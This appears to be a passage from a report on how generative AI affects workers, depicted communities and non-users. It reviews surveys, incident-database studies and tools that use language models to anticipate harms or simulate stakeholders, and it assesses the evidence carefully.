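Data workers report poor conditions in the US as well as in Africa. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a union of Google workers (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent said they were paid for that time. More than half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs.

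The same workers valued the flexible hours and the chance to work from home. A third said they had a disability, and some could not have taken an ordinary job. An assessor who recorded only harms might recommend that a developer end such contracts, even though many of these workers wanted to keep the job and improve its terms. The union recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so dissatisfied people may be over-represented. Some of the report's percentages are also inconsistent, such as the share of independent contractors, which it gives as both 19 and 23 percent.

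Pay also varies greatly. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) includes 19 content moderators in the US, of whom 58 percent earned at least $90,000 a year. The group spent an average of 4.7 hours a day on potentially distressing images, and 17 of the 19 had reviewed material showing the abuse of children. Low pay and exposure to such material are therefore separate impacts, and raising wages would address only the first.

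Companies dispute some of these reports. Scale AI, which organises data work for AI developers, told AFP (2025) that it warns workers about disturbing topics in advance, lets them stop a task at any time and pays at least the local minimum wage. An assessor could check these claims by asking for the warnings and pay records. According to GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German government, this rarely happens because policy debates tend to focus on the effects of finished systems, such as bias, and neglect how companies produce them.

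### Disabled people in generated pictures

Bias is the best-covered subject in almost every framework, but studies with people whom image generators depict badly show specific problems that the word "bias" doesn't identify. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) summarises an earlier survey in which people with various disabilities judged a large collection of generated pictures. They found that the models often showed a disabled person as a wheelchair user, or as sad or lonely. The wheelchair or other device was sometimes more visible than the person. The people pictured also varied little in age, gender and race, and other research found that models defaulted to white people.

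Suppose an evaluator asks an image generator for a hundred pictures of office workers and counts how many include someone with a disability. A developer could raise that count by adding a wheelchair to every tenth picture, but the model would still leave out people who are blind or have dwarfism, and would still render the wheelchair better than the person using it. Each of these failures needs its own test, which an evaluator can write only after someone has noticed the failure.

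For *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), researchers asked three disability organisations to set the standard themselves. One represented people who are blind or have low vision, and two represented people with dwarfism, one in richer countries and the other in the Global South. Each signed a contract that included financial support, worked on the project for three to four months, and compiled a library of 400 images with notes. Including two groups for dwarfism allows for possible regional differences in how people want to be pictured, which a single score for disability would hide.

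This method gives communities more influence than a survey does, because their examples define a good picture. It also depends on who leads each organisation. A volunteer coordinated the work in each one, and 400 images that an organisation's active members like may not suit everyone it represents.

### An outsider's view of South Asia

In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, all at Google, studied image generators with people from South Asia. The researchers concluded that the models can reproduce an outsider's view of South Asian cultures. They traced this to unequal power within the region and between it and the rest of the world, and connected the models' failures to the marginalisation participants already experienced.

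Showing a place only as an outsider sees it is a different problem from insulting a group or leaving it out. A picture of a South Asian street could contain no factual error or offensive detail and still include only what a foreign visitor would photograph. It might pass a test that checks for stereotypes one by one, even though a resident could see at once that it was not made for people like her. Inequality within the region makes this harder to fix, because a developer who consulted only people from a dominant group could replace one distorted view with another.

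*Back to the Communities* (2025) concludes that members of a culture are the best judges of whether a picture suits it. Its evaluation method allows for uncertainty, disagreement and feelings. This makes the results harder to turn into a ranking of models, which a newspaper choosing a generator might want. But if half of a community's members find a picture respectful and half find it demeaning, an average score of "acceptable" would misrepresent both groups.

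Studies of this kind find failures but do not measure how often they occur, and developers have since replaced the models of 2023. An evaluator should therefore use the findings to decide what to check in a new model. The newspaper, for example, might ask residents from the town's minorities how well its generator depicts them.

### Who was harmed in 499 incidents

Surveys and community studies reach people whom researchers thought to ask, while incident databases start from events that volunteers and editors usually learn of through the press. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined two of these databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative system was at fault. Two of the researchers read every incident and recorded what went wrong, what harm resulted and who suffered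 it. Several of the team later ran the survey about the invented chatbot Waso.

Incidents can harm people who deliberately interacted with the system (individual users, organisations that use it, and developers) or people who did not (other individuals and organisations, communities, and society at large). Most incidents harmed someone in the second group. Harm to people's autonomy, which includes impersonation, was the most common category, and in all but one case it affected individuals or organisations other than the user. Political and economic harms affected society in all but one case. Only harm to reputation tended to fall on those who had used or built the system.

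The table shows some of the problems that contributed to the incidents. One incident can involve several.

| Problem | Incidents | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | Fraud, disinformation, defamation, sexual deepfakes |
| Problematic data collection and use | 86 | Training on people's data without informed consent |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | AI output where people expected human work |
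| Hallucination | 56 | False statements presented as fact |
| Improper use | 23 | Professional work that the user did not check properly |
| Contested use | 7 | Disputes over whether someone used AI |
| Resource demands | 3 | The physical and human cost of running AI |

The misquoted councillor is therefore typical of the people in the databases. According to Li and colleagues, tests of a model's capabilities mostly protect its users, and protecting everyone else requires studying how people use the model.

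Judging by the incidents, evaluators also seem to have concentrated on the wrong kind of output. In its 2023 survey, the DeepMind team found mostly evaluations of text and none of video. Systems that produce text alone were involved in only 219 of the 499 incidents, and video accounted for 76.

The researchers identified one harm in the analysis that they had not found in any earlier list, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". Their example is magazines that received so many poor AI-generated stories that editors closed online submissions. The editors had more to read, and human writers lost a place to send their work. This is an occupational impact on people who may never have used AI, and it appeared in the records because the closures were public.

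The finding that most victims are not users needs some caution. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst plausible outcome. If an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by how many people a harm could affect, which favours harm to society over harm to a single user. Julia De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues had analysed 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the vast majority harmed the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which makes impersonation easy. They may be right, and a separate study of speech generators supports their explanation, but the methods also differed, because Velázquez's team used language models to classify its incidents.

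### Losses that never become incidents

Both databases define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires it to be sudden. A deepfake of a politician fits this definition well because it has a date, a victim and a picture that newspapers can print. An illustrator's loss of work fits less well because it is usually gradual, as one editor after another stops offering commissions.

Creators appear in the databases when a particular picture causes a controversy, as when a publisher used AI art on the cover of a novel. The researchers considered whether such cases might indicate a slower decline in the value of human art, but did not code for this because it would have been speculative. The databases can therefore include a dispute over one cover but miss commissions that ended without a dispute. Environmental harms are also underrecorded. Li and colleagues found so few that they omitted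 the category from one of their charts, although data centres consume electricity every day.

Companies have no general duty to report problems they discover during development, and employees may hide their use of AI at work. The databases can also miss much of the harm from contested use. It contributed to only seven incidents, yet artists in Jiang's survey described a routine fear of false accusations. An artist who records her drawing sessions to protect herself loses time every week, but journalists are unlikely to report it.

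Even when an occupational problem leads to an incident, the record may not show it. If the reporter with ten drafts approved an invented quotation, the coders would probably list hallucination and improper use, as they did for lawyers who cited court cases that AI had made up. Both labels would be accurate, but the newspaper couldn't learn from them that she had too many drafts to check.

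## Language models used to suggest impacts and stand in for stakeholders

Consulting reporters, freelancers and data workers takes time and money that a small newspaper may not have. Researchers have therefore asked language models to list a system's possible impacts, and sometimes to judge risks from the viewpoint of the people affected. Models quickly list many plausible harms, but there is much less evidence that they broaden an assessment.

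### How AHA! generates harms

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *AHA!*, describe an early tool whose name stands for "Anticipating Harms of AI". It works in five steps:

1. The assessor briefly describes how an organisation will use an AI system and chooses the failures to consider, such as wrongly rejecting someone.
2. GPT-3 lists the stakeholders, including people with no direct contact with the system, such as a job applicant's family.
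3. The tool makes a grid with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each failure.
4. For each pairing, it writes the start of a short story. In one, the reader is a job applicant whom the system has wrongly found unqualified, and the text breaks off at "you may be harmed because".
5. Paid online workers and GPT-3 complete the stories, and the assessor reviews the harms they describe.

The researchers tried this on five uses: hiring, loan applications, social media moderation, detecting toxic language in workplace email, and diagnosing disease. They wrote the list of hiring stakeholders by hand as an example for GPT-3, then refined the lists it produced for the other uses. The online workers and GPT-3 supplied 4,113 completions, and the researchers judged only 7 percent meaningless. The harms included job insecurity, pointless extra work and loss of satisfaction at work, three harms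 that most general lists combine in one entry.

People and GPT-3 identified about the same number of kinds of harm. For workplace email, the online workers averaged 13.7 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 averaged 14.1, and the two together reached 19.2. The combined set had six completions per story instead of three, so three more from either source alone might have produced part of the increase. GPT-3 wrote more about well-being, poor service and lost opportunities, while people wrote more about legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals.

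AHA! misses some harms because every story begins with a failure. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that a system can also do harm when it works as intended. The newspaper's illustrator loses commissions because the generator makes usable pictures, so no column in the grid would prompt a story about her. All five test systems also made yes-or-no decisions, and a "false positive" has no obvious equivalent in a picture generator.

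*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that avoids this problem. It takes the instructions a developer has written for a language model and suggests possible uses, then stakeholders for each use, then harms to those stakeholders. Users can edit the suggestions or add their own at any step. The list of stakeholders could include an illustrator even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Automating a rights assessment

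*Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024) presents AFRIA, a version of AHA! without the online workers, intended for smaller organisations that might struggle with the EU's duty to assess impacts on fundamental rights. AFRIA used GPT-3.5, and 93.7 percent of the results the researchers could assess contained a meaningful harm, almost the same as AHA!'s rate.

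AFRIA was much worse at identifying which fundamental rights each harm affected, with only 58.2 percent of those results meaningful. Some gave a right the wrong name. One described possible discrimination against qualified applicants but listed it as a violation of the hiring manager's rights. AFRIA also rated almost every harm as severe and likely, which would not help an assessor decide what to deal with first. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a small organisation without a lawyer would find it hard to tell.

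The high score for harms is also less impressive than it looks, because a harm could count as meaningful even if every assessor would have thought of it. Zhang and colleagues required only that it be plausible, be actually harmful and affect the stakeholder in question.

### News coverage as a yardstick

To find out what a model leaves out, researchers need something to compare its answers with. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) used news coverage for this comparison in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*. Diakopoulos also worked on the study in which Europeans wrote stories about generative AI.

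Researchers collected 91,930 English-language articles about AI from 266 outlets in 30 countries, published between January 2020 and June 2023. GPT-3.5 summarised the negative impacts mentioned in each article and separately described the technology without mentioning its drawbacks. About 19 percent of the articles mentioned a negative impact. Software sorted these impacts into ten groups, which the researchers named.

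They then gave 514 of the neutral descriptions to several models and asked for one negative impact each time. GPT-4 and a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, answered without extra training. The researchers had trained two others, GPT-3 and the base version of Mistral-7B, on impacts reported in the news. The table shows what share of impacts fell into six of the ten categories, both in the news sample and in three models' answers.

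| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts, such as disinformation and bias | 42% | 27% | 25% | 42% |
| Privacy | 17% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Economic impacts, such as job losses | 10% | 25% | 33% | 14% |
| AI governance, such as lack of accountability | 7% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| AI-generated content that people cannot recognise | 2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
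| Safety of autonomous vehicles and drones | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

GPT-4 missed two categories, but they were also rare in the news sample, with about ten and six examples. It also suggested too few governance and societal impacts, which is better evidence of a gap. Rating each answer separately would not have revealed this gap, since the researchers rated 99 percent of GPT-4's answers very plausible.

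The models without special training mentioned economic impacts two to three times as often as the news did, so they hardly neglected jobs. But job loss is among the best-known worries about AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not divide the economic category further, so their figures don't show whether any model mentioned a less familiar problem, such as a reporter having too many drafts to check.

News coverage is also an incomplete benchmark. Environmental harm appeared too rarely to get its own category, and the researchers noticed that people's loss of agency, which other lists include, was missing. A model trained on these articles would learn the same omissions. Asking for a single impact also encourages the most obvious answer, so GPT-4 might have filled some of the gaps if asked for a longer list. These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical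 interest, although the method would work equally well on current models.

### Brainstorming with and without AI

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether a model helps people who are already discussing impacts together. Two of the three had also worked on ExploreGen, the tool that lists uses of facial recognition.

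They first developed their assistant in five workshops with 28 people. An early version, based on GPT-4.1, posted its own ideas on the team's digital whiteboard every few minutes. Participants found this intrusive, and one called it patronising. The final version responded only when someone asked for a hint, a new idea, a sorted set of notes or a list of related real incidents.

In the main experiment, 54 other people took part in ten workshops in England in the summer of 2025. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and they included researchers, students and private-sector employees. Six teams considered a chatbot companion for emotional support, and four considered a medical system for allocating donated kidneys. Each team imagined that it worked for the company developing the system. Half the teams for each system had the assistant.

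The teams also used different brainstorming methods. Some traced the consequences of the system becoming common, then the consequences of those consequences. Others imagined what a particular person would see, hear, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams started with a blank page. All the teams listed benefits and risks, then proposed mitigations.

Five raters scored each item, mainly for plausibility, likelihood, importance, originality and how easy it was to engage with. They came from a pool of 90 people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly. The table shows how many items the teams produced.

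| | Chatbot, without AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, without AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

Teams with the assistant produced 48 percent more items for the chatbot, and raters found them more plausible, more likely and more important. The teams produced 41 percent more items for the kidney system according to these counts, but the paper's text gives 22 percent, which matches the increase in benefits alone. Quality improved less for the kidney system. The risks were more specific to it and the mitigations more effective, but the benefits were less specific, and most other scores hardly changed.

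Most of the extra items were benefits and mitigations. The number of risks rose by 20 percent for the chatbot and 10 percent for the kidney system, a modest gain for an assessor who mainly wants to find harms. The comparison also included very few teams, with three per group for the chatbot and two per group for the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference.

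The experiment shows that the assistant increased the number of impacts, but it does not establish that the assistant widened their range. Raters judged how imaginative each item was and whether it was unique to the system. For the chatbot's risks, both scores were almost the same with and without AI. Govers and colleagues argue that more items with the same average uniqueness indicate diverse ideas. But ten versions of one risk could all be rated unique if that risk was specific to the chatbot.

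The researchers noticed that the risks people named were more often about society and the long term, whereas the assistant's mostly concerned the model's capabilities. The assistant's instructions may have contributed to this difference. They required it to label each new risk with one of the six areas from Weidinger's list. For hints, they listed ten possible gaps, including "economic displacement" but nothing about working conditions. Participants were also told to look for risks that developers could realistically address, which would discourage them from mentioning a publisher's quotas.

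Using the assistant made participants less anxious about the chatbot, more confident about assessing risks, and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Perhaps they had good reason, since they had also found more remedies. But an assessment tool that makes people more comfortable with a product could also make them less careful. One participant said that under time pressure, team members became "less critical of what the tool said". The kidney teams' attitudes did not change significantly.

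Fewer than a quarter of the assisted teams' ideas came directly from the assistant. Participants preferred to think for themselves first and turned to it when they ran out of ideas or time. They used it most consistently to sort their notes, and they valued the real incidents it found.

### Stakeholders invented by a model

In *Who Sees the Risk?*, Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) had language models judge the risks of three systems from the viewpoints of different stakeholders. The systems were one that decides whether a patient needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle, and software that blocks suspicious bank transactions.

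GPT-4o named nine stakeholders for each system, such as surgeons, patients and family members. The researchers put each stakeholder into a short description, for example "surgeons using" the diagnosis system, and had a model reword it in six ways. A tool from IBM, where most of the team worked, then used a language model to select risks from the company's own list. The researchers counted a risk for a stakeholder only if the tool selected it for every wording, ignoring wordings that produced no risks. Another program generated reasons for and against each judgement.

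The researchers recorded a conflict if the results differed for any two stakeholders. They found conflicts on 20 of 30 risks for the bank software, 14 of 25 for the vehicle and 10 of 47 for the diagnosis system. They also designed an interactive chart that shows which stakeholders disagree and why.

These conflicts are weak evidence of what real people would disagree about. The tool worked from a description that mentioned surgeons, not from surgeons' opinions. The strict rule can also create a conflict by accident if the tool drops a risk after a small change in one stakeholder's wording. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations, and they leave feedback from real stakeholders to future work. Until someone collects that feedback, a company could use the chart to prepare questions for surgeons and patients, but could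 not justifiably claim to know their views.

### Familiar answers and flattened groups

Because a language model learns from existing text, it may repeat the harms that people already write about most. When Herdel and colleagues built ExploreGen, they expected GPT-4 to list only the best-known uses of facial recognition unless they told it where else to look, so they gave it 46 areas of life to consider. They took 40 from the EU's AI Act and its amendments, and six from a discussion among eight members of their research group. With this list, GPT-4 found some uses that a search of research papers had missed, such as checking the identity of remote workers. Much of the variety therefore depended on choices people had made beforehand.

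The categories missing from GPT-4's answers about the news also support this objection. So does a 2025 paper by Lennart Meincke and colleagues, which Govers and colleagues cite, whose title states that ChatGPT reduces the diversity of ideas in brainstorming. Non-disclosure agreements prevent some data workers from describing their experiences publicly, so models cannot learn from those accounts.

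A model may also give every member of a group the same typical view. The evidence for this is less direct, because none of the tests described here compared a model's imitation of a group with answers from real members. Yadav and colleagues cite research in which adding personal characteristics to a prompt only modestly improved a model's simulation of people. Their own method also removes variety by discarding any risk that the tool selects inconsistently.

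An assessor who asks a model for "the illustrator's view" gets one answer, and may not realise that some artists' bosses or clients encourage them to use AI while others discourage it. Online workers can't replace stakeholders either. Buçinca and colleagues warn that these workers tend to be young and white, and most of those in the AHA! study were imagining someone else's situation, so their answers, like GPT-3's, didn't come from first-hand experience.

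### Preparing for real consultation

Defenders of these tools mostly claim only that the tools can help assessors prepare before consulting anyone. Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in responsible AI, seven of them from one large technology company. Each thought of some harms alone, then looked at the tool's results, and all nine found plausible harms they believed they would have missed. One said they should have thought of the people who moderate social media posts.

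*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) similarly describes such tools as a way to guide analysis with realistic examples and help developers consider a wider range of consequences. Zhang and colleagues see AFRIA as useful at the earliest stage, when only developers and product owners are involved and may be thinking mainly about the product's value.

Some tools also connect the harms a language model suggests to documented ones. According to *RiskLens* (2026), Farsight finds incident reports that resemble a developer's project, and BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. Real cases make a harm harder to dismiss as speculation, although incident databases contain few reports of lost commissions.

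Several of the specialists feared that teams would copy the tool's answers into a form without thinking, or would have to sort through hundreds of harms to find the few they could act on. Buçinca and colleagues therefore recommend using AHA! mainly as a second check, after a team has made its own list. The brainstorming teams also preferred this order.

The interviews and workshops ended too soon to show whether anyone then contacted the people on the list. The newspaper's editor could list everyone the generator might affect, ask a model who is missing, and learn that she had forgotten freelance illustrators and the AI company's data workers. She would still have to call the illustrators to find out how much work they had lost, and ask the AI company how to reach the contractor.
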